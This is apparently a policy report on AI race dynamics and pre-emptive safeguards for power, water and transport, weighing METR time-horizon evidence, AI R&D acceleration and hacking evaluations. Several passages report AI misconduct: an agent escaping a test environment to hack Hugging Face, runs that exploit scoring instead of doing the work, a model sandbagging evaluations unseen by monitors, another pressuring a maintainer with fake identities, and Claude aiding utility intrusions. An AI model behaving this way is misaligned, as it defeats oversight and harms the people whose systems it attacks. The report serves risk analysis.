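# AI Race Dynamics and Pre-emptive Safeguards for Critical Infrastructure

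## The question and the background needed to judge it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals, communications and payments. Companies and states are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and some people argue that this competition leaves no time to wait for a disaster before protecting infrastructure. They call for pre-emptive safeguards, which are protections put in place before anyone has shown that the harm occurs.

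A legislator may have to vote on a bill that requires water utilities to meet security standards, or on one that requires AI developers to test their models before release. A utility manager may have to choose between spending next year's budget on separating the pump controls from the office network and spending it on replacing old mains. The cost of a safeguard is certain and immediate, while the failure it would prevent may never happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

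The phrase "has not happened" needs some care after the summer of 2026. Early that August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a British newspaper's report that a break-in shut a UK power plant for four days without affecting the country's wider supply. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of controller involved in the water attacks. AI has therefore probably already helped with attacks on infrastructure, though it is unclear how much of the disruption depended on it. Nothing on the scale of a regional blackout has followed.

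Even so, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) found that the attacks increased support within weeks for stricter oversight of utilities and for more money to help them. Rules usually follow an incident in this way. The argument for pre-emptive safeguards is that AI makes waiting for an incident too slow.

### Infrastructure and the machines that run it

Since 2001, the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* has defined a system as critical if its loss "would have a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress also set a goal there that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and do as little damage as possible. A two-day boil-water notice in one town roughly meets that standard, but a month without power across several states does not, and failures of that size are the ones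 that could justify expensive precautions. The definition does not settle which substations or pumping stations qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing for lawmakers that quotes the 2001 definition, lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among four areas of enduring concern.

All of these sectors depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Information technology (IT), the kind found in any office, handles data. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that OT exists in every critical infrastructure. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the level in the tank. A programmable logic controller, a small computer near the pump, compares that level with a target and starts or stops the pump. A distant control centre collects readings from the controller every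 few seconds or every minute, shows them to an operator and can send a new target. An engineer, a hacker or an AI agent that can write to the controller can therefore move water.

Office IT security practices do not transfer well to this equipment. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), IT security is mainly concerned with the confidentiality and integrity of data, and a brief interruption is tolerable. In OT, human safety comes first, then the physical process, and even a momentary stop may be unacceptable. An office can install a security update overnight and reboot, but a plant's supplier and its operator both have to test the update, and the operator often has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some controllers lack the memory for modern security functions. Office components last three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 years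 or more, so a controller that a utility buys today may still be running a pump in 2040.

Much of the exposure that worries people about AI existed before AI. Older operational technology was protected by accident, because it ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols and had little contact with the outside world. Operators have since moved to standard networks and remote access, which saves money but gives intruders a way in. Hazardous plants such as refineries also have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers traditionally kept that system apart from everything else, but some modern designs let it exchange data with the ordinary controls.

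### Frontier models, superintelligence and racing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Narrow AI, such as a program that only forecasts electricity demand, does one job. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, distinguishes frontier systems by their ability to adapt to context, reason across mixed sources of information, use outside tools and support work that runs partly without people. A model stops being a frontier model when more capable ones appear, but it keeps its abilities. If its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), nobody can withdraw access later.

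Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No released model fits that description. Many water plants have weaknesses that a moderately skilled attacker can already use, so most of the case for protecting them does not depend on whether superintelligence is ever built. Superintelligence matters more to arguments for stopping AI development, since such a system might get around any protection people could design.

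Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to move faster, or take less care, because a rival might succeed first. A company can bring a launch forward without taking less care if it hires engineers and buys chips but keeps its safety tests intact. It can also drop half the tests without changing its launch date. Rapid progress in AI therefore does not by itself show that competition has made anyone careless.

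A pre-emptive safeguard is a precaution, like a flood wall. The term does not cover sabotaging a competitor's data centres or attacking another state's AI programme. The word "pre-emptive" could suggest such acts because in military strategy it describes an attack on an opponent who seems about to strike.

### Three routes to harm

In an AI-assisted attack, a person decides to do the damage and AI makes it easier. The clearest public example comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued in August. Hackers were using AI to write attack scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, for a common family of industrial controllers. The agencies judged that this dramatically cut the expertise and time such attacks require. They thought the activity was likely reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption,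 and they reported no outages caused by the scripts. Experts who spoke to Sabin saw a somewhat smaller change. They said AI lets hackers exploit existing weaknesses faster and with less training, but has not fundamentally changed how they get in. Brian Proctor, who has a commercial interest because his company tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an attack and that the second half takes little effort.

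An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, can also do harm by acting outside its authorisation. For example, a utility might let an agent read fault reports, and the agent might try to clear a fault by changing a controller it had no permission to touch, without anyone intending it to. Something similar happened outside critical infrastructure in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face, an online host for AI models and datasets. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described the agent as having run amok. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected that description because the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. The distinction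 matters little to the owner of the invaded system. However, breaking into a web platform is quite different from operating a substation, and the incident doesn't show whether an agent could operate one.

Finally, AI that a utility has built into its own operations can fail without an attacker or a breach of permissions. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that if an AI-enabled control system breaks down at an electric or water utility, customers might lose power or water.

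CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, classifies the threats differently. In guidelines summarised by SecurityWeek, it groups them into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. An agent that exceeds its permissions would presumably count there as a design failure. This report treats it separately because the organisation that suffers the damage may have no connection with the one that deployed the agent. In that case, better design at the victim's own plant would not have removed the cause.

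Real events may also combine the routes. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator that uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An adversary tampers with a document source the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which spreads the strain to neighbouring systems and delays recovery. The event begins as an attack and ends as an operational failure, so a utility prepared for only one of these would catch only part of it.

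### Two kinds of safeguard

An operator protection is a safeguard at the infrastructure itself. Examples are separating the control network from the office network, taking controllers off the public internet, and keeping staff who can run the plant by hand. Limits that a utility places on its own AI are also operator protections. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" when the AI has narrow permissions, a person must approve its consequential actions, and the operator can reverse what it did.

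A model limit is a safeguard on the AI model: testing before release, restricted access, or withdrawal. Staged access is a milder version that gives testers and defenders a model before the public gets it. The most drastic version is to stop developing more capable models.

Operator protections work against all three routes and do not depend on knowing which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. Their weakness is that very many organisations have to carry them out, including small towns with hardly any security staff. Model limits need the cooperation of far fewer organisations. They can make AI-assisted attacks harder and can keep a badly behaved agent in the laboratory, but they do much less to protect a utility that relies on an ordinary, approved system for a job the system cannot do. They do nothing about capable open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

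### The argument in five premises

The full case for acting early needs five claims, and each can fail separately.

1. **The relevant capabilities are rising fast.** "Relevant" is the important word. Progress in mathematics or essay writing counts only so far as it carries over to finding software flaws, understanding industrial equipment or acting for long periods without supervision.
2. **Racing weakens the care that developers and governments take.** Good evidence would be a developer that cut its testing because a rival was about to launch, or a government that dropped a rule for fear of falling behind another country.
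3. **Safeguards have a longer lead time than the warning time.** Lead time runs from the start of the decision to working protection. Warning time runs from the first usable evidence of a dangerous capability to its harmful use. If a safeguard takes four years and the warning comes one year ahead, a government that waits for the warning leaves a gap of three years. If the figures are the other way round, it can afford to wait.
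4. **The expected harm avoided exceeds the cost.** The expected harm avoided is the probability of a severe event, multiplied by the damage it would do and by the share of that damage the safeguard would prevent. The cost includes lost benefits of AI as well as money, and also the value of keeping a hard-to-reverse choice open until more is known.
5. **The safeguard works and does not create a worse risk.** A hasty security update can stop the plant it was supposed to protect, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. A limit on a model can keep it from defenders while attackers turn to another one.

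A race that makes developers less careful probably also speeds up capabilities and shortens the warning time, so evidence for premise 2 tends to make premises 1 and 3 more likely too. Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises as if they were independent would therefore usually underestimate the probability that all five are true.

Not every safeguard depends on every premise. Operator protections don't need premise 2, because a controller open to the internet is a danger however careful AI developers are. The cheapest protections barely need premise 1, because existing attackers and ordinary faults may already justify the expense. They do need premises 4 and 5. Premise 3 determines the timing, which matters most for slow work such as replacing controllers and least for a setting that an engineer can change in an afternoon.

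The case for model limits depends on more of the argument. Requiring testing before release depends on premise 1, since tests would find little if models had no dangerous capabilities. It also depends on some reason to think that developers would not test properly voluntarily. Racing is one such reason, but inexperience or cost-cutting would also suffice.

A halt to development needs all five premises, including premise 2. Even if no amount of care could make the next model safe, careful developers who knew this would stop by themselves, and careful governments would make sure they did. An imposed halt has a purpose only if something prevents this, and its advocates usually point to competition. Competition also makes premise 5 harder to meet. If one country stops and its rivals continue, a developer over whom that country has no influence may still build the dangerous model. Stronger evidence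 of a race therefore gives more reason to want a halt, but makes it less likely that any single government could make one work.

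## How fast dangerous AI capabilities are advancing

Premise 1 needs evidence about abilities that could harm a power grid or a water supply, but most measurements of AI progress concern software and research in general. These general measures are older and have more critics, so their flaws are easier to see. Tests of hacking skill are more relevant, but they are newer, and the company that sells a model often runs them.

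### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Length means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

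log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t

Here p is the model's probability of success, t is the human time, and the researchers choose a and b to fit the curve to the model's results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the model's "50% time horizon" is the t at which log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is shorter, since models succeed more reliably on easier tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares models with contractors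 who are new to the job, and an engineer who has looked after the same system for years would need much less time than they do.

The time horizons of the best models grew from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to about five hours in January 2026. That month the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that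 take a person about a work week.

The doubling time depends on which years are included. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but about 131 days for models since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate of 129 days for the recent period, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Faisal reports the newest figure, 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is within the interval, though at the fast end, so it isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration.

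Estimates of individual models' time horizons are far less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the set were hard enough to separate the best models, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Human times are also scarce for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 in the January set. Metavert reports that, on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, typically because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

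In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in human task times throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

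Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the straight line that METR's formula uses to relate human time to difficulty for an AI. Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model that could do the shorter tasks could soon do the longer ones. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked. The criticism does not weaken the recent figures in the same way, because Fithian's curve is close to METR's line above 30 minutes.

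A more serious limit is the kind of task measured. METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best where success is easy to verify. In the November update, METR added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in two of these tasks, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

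This limit is only partly reassuring for infrastructure. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and the attacker usually finds out at once, so hacking resembles the tasks on which AI has improved fastest. But predicting what will happen to a particular water network when a certain valve closes takes local knowledge, and nobody can practise on the real system thousands of times.

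### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, future progress may be faster than past trends suggest. METR sent staff into Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether this was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

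METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so this doesn't mean the models are twice as capable. Frontier models often differ by only a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives public index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

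METR's estimate is sensitive to the analyst's choices. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived in April 2026, with no change in the rate before or after, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

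METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

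METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might make its rivals faster. This is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. But legislators are left with METR's word and an index whose result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

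Anthropic has its own threshold for such acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy: Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

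Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and computing power keeps growing as before, the rate of algorithmic progress must triple for the overall rate to double. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress speeding up by a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. In a simple economic model that weights labour and experiments equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that the present speed-up is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

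The agreement between those last two numbers is weak support, because Cotra's result depends on the assumed weights and staff are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, because previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A direct experiment is more informative, though much narrower. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models on one task, so it can't confirm a tenfold gain over working without AI, but it does suggest that one recent generation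 of models made a clear difference to people doing this kind of research.

### Evidence of slower progress

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

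A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to give a different account. In an interview that The News International (2026) covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. The two statements could both be true, because if discoveries are getting harder, AI may have to help more each year just to keep progress steady. However, the October report is stronger evidence than an interview because it has data behind it. DeepMind may also simply be behind Anthropic in using AI for research.

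*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons with what OpenAI and Google found when they studied their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation from capability scores to METR's scale gave the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

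Some of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam discusses three objections: the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and some of the tasks that employees gave to AI may have been impossible. METR had also warned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and had found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, and these objections seem unlikely to explain all of it. Epoch AI, an independent research group, has found the same weakness in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

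Growth in computing power has slowed as well. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, however much AI helps them come up with ideas, so the slowdown is a reason to expect less acceleration than the Anthropic result alone would suggest. Even so, the computing power sold each quarter still doubles every nine months.

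The general evidence strongly supports rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers. It is much less certain that progress is accelerating across the industry. Progress has probably accelerated at one company, though most of the evidence is secret, while another company says its progress hasn't.

### What the hacking tests found

The clearest public evidence on cyber capability concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI classifies its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

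- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner does not allow. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so defenders have no update to install.

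OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. Its first model at the High level had appeared about seven months earlier, in February. Between the two, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. That score is hard to interpret by itself because the flaws were already public, so the training data may have included descriptions or solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. These flaws had been disclosed only between June and August 2026. On this test, Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than GPT-5.6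 Sol did, and it used far less text.

During this test Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its solutions. This is stronger evidence of capability than the perfect score, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. Twenty problems in one piece of software are still a small sample. In what OpenAI calls expert-led assessments, outside experts or staff then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. In both cases it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

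OpenAI obtained the V8 results with a version of Astra meant for approved defenders, so they demonstrate the model's capabilities but not how much of them ordinary customers can use. The published examples also fit the first condition much better than the second. Finding flaws in a browser is only part of an attack on an organisation, which would also involve choosing targets, moving through unfamiliar networks and avoiding detection. Although the threshold refers to "critical systems", none of the tests in the announcement involved operational technology. A browser flaw could help an intruder get into a utility's office network, but the tests don't show what the intruder could then do to the pumps.

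A model's capability also differs from its inclination to exceed its permissions, which is one route to harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The more capable model behaved better in this situation, but a test modelled on one known incident can't cover other kinds of incidents.

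The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The person maintained software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bot Mutiny attributes this account to Anthropic and adds that the Institute's investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm. A count of the software flaws the model can find would miss this kind of capability.

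### Two years at three speeds

A doubling time of four months is close to METR's recent trend. Seven months is close to the longer trend since 2019. Twelve months would be a marked slowdown, perhaps because of a shortage of chips or because the remaining tasks are harder to train on. If H is the horizon today and d the doubling time in months, the horizon after m months is

H × 2^(m/d)

The length of tasks that models can finish would double six times in two years at the fastest of these rates and twice at the slowest. The table starts from tasks that take a person a 40-hour work week, roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra. Its last column gives the time until models could finish half of the tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

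| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold | 2,560 hours | 1.9 years |
| 7 months | about 11-fold | about 430 hours | 3.3 years |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 160 hours | 5.6 years |

After two years, the fastest path is 16 times as high as the slowest. Even a small change in the doubling time, from four months to 3.6, would raise growth over two years from 64-fold to about 100-fold.

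For planning, an error in the speed is usually worse than an error in the starting point, which has less influence on the dates. If the true horizon today were lower by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, each date in the last column would be 1.2 doublings later, which is about five months on the fastest path and 14 on the slowest.

The exception is an error as large as the one Naam alleges. Starting from 12 minutes, the 80% horizon for real office work would reach about 13 hours after two years on the fastest path, a little over two hours on the middle one and 48 minutes on the slowest. The table suits planners who expect attackers to need the kind of skill that METR tests, but those who think attacks on infrastructure resemble messy work inside a company have reason to expect much more time. The hacking results support using the table for breaking into common software, but provide little evidence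 about the rest of an attack.

None of these calculations gives the probability of a blackout. A horizon four times as long does not make an attack four times as likely or four times as damaging.

### Saturated tests and self-assessment

Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, that test cannot measure further improvement. Astra's successor cannot score above 100% on ExploitBench, and METR's January tasks were similarly limited for models with time horizons above 16 hours. Harder tests take months to build, and calibrating them requires paying experts to spend days or weeks on each task. As a result, measurements are often least reliable for the newest models, which regulators most need to know about.

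Models may also hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing, when testers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI found no general tendency to break rules, and on the whole Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can underperform undetected.

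The companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report included the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

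A factor just below two describes almost the same situation as one just above it, but the difference matters because the threshold is two. Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from crossing that threshold, calculated the factor itself. However, it let outsiders see the private version, which revealed the discrepancy.

Outside evaluators are not fully independent either. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it had free access to the company's models, and one team member had received and declined a job offer there. Anthropic could delete passages from the published report, and METR pointed out that criticising the deletions might affect its future access to companies. METR disclosed these arrangements, and they are better than none, but a regulator relying on the results would want a right of access that didn't depend on the company's goodwill.

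### Forecasts of superintelligence

The measurements are even less useful for predicting when superintelligence will arrive. METR's time horizons compare AI with people on tasks with known human completion times, which excludes tasks that no person could finish. No score on an index of test results marks the point at which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly everything. To predict a date from either measure, a forecaster has to assume that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to judgment, and that AI's contributions to research will produce AI that can contribute even more.

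On those assumptions, superintelligence could arrive very soon. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd is forecasting a milestone that would come before superintelligence. A laboratory whose research ran without people might reach superintelligence soon afterwards, or it might wait a long time for chips and experiments.

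Naam thinks that data from inside OpenAI and Google undermine such forecasts, including *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement. He calculates that the scenario's task lengths at 80% reliability are more than 100 times what either company found in its own work. Mowshowitz thinks reality is several months ahead of the same scenario, based on the acceleration at Anthropic. They disagree so sharply because Naam is looking at how well AI does ordinary work, while Mowshowitz is looking at how quickly test scores rise.

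Two recent forecasts of AI progress were too conservative, which is a reason to take early dates seriously. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 felt much too conservative to her by March, and the work week that Faisal reports for Astra has since exceeded it. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. But both forecasts concerned the measures that have risen fastest, and underestimating test scores does not show that a forecaster expects superintelligence too late.

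## Whether those capabilities can disrupt power, water and transport

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra involved a browser and an operating system. Cutting off a town's electricity takes several more steps. An attacker usually gets into the utility's office network, crosses into the operational technology, learns how the physical process works, and then stops or damages it. Even then, the harm stays small if the safety systems and staff can contain it. AI may be excellent at one of these steps and add little at another.

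### What hackers managed without AI

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The hackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments, stolen the passwords that staff used to reach the control systems remotely, and studied how the companies ran their grids. They then opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and disabled some of the equipment that would have let the companies close them remotely. Crews restored power within about six hours because they could still run the grid manually, driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

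US agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group apparently chose to stop before causing damage, but the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a crisis or war. *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (Snow, 2026) lists this kind of advance positioning among the key risks for water utilities. The intrusions also show that a capable state is interested in transport, but there is much less public evidence of physical disruption there than in power and water.

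AI had no known part in either case. A patient state can therefore do this without AI, but AI might let more people do the same, and in more places at once.

### What AI adds at each step

AI has made the clearest difference inside office networks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, describes what happened at the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious scripts that AI had generated. Claude had written a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks and collecting passwords, and revised it whenever something failed. All the techniques were publicly known, but AI reduced days or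 weeks of programming to hours.

The attacker had shown no interest in operational technology. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connecting the business systems to the industrial ones, recognised its importance and looked for a way through. It read the supplier's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control network. An ordinary login stopped the attack, although it might not have if the password had been a default one. It is more worrying that Claude identified the industrial systems for an attacker who knew little about them.

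Many utilities have no such barrier because their controllers are directly on the internet, so an intruder can skip the office network. TechRadar reports that, according to CISA, hackers targeted over 100 exposed US water systems in July 2026. CISA (2026) warned that even utilities with mature security should check their connections, since operators or suppliers may have installed undocumented cellular modems.

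In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says hackers might once have needed to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. AI can now do much of that work. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

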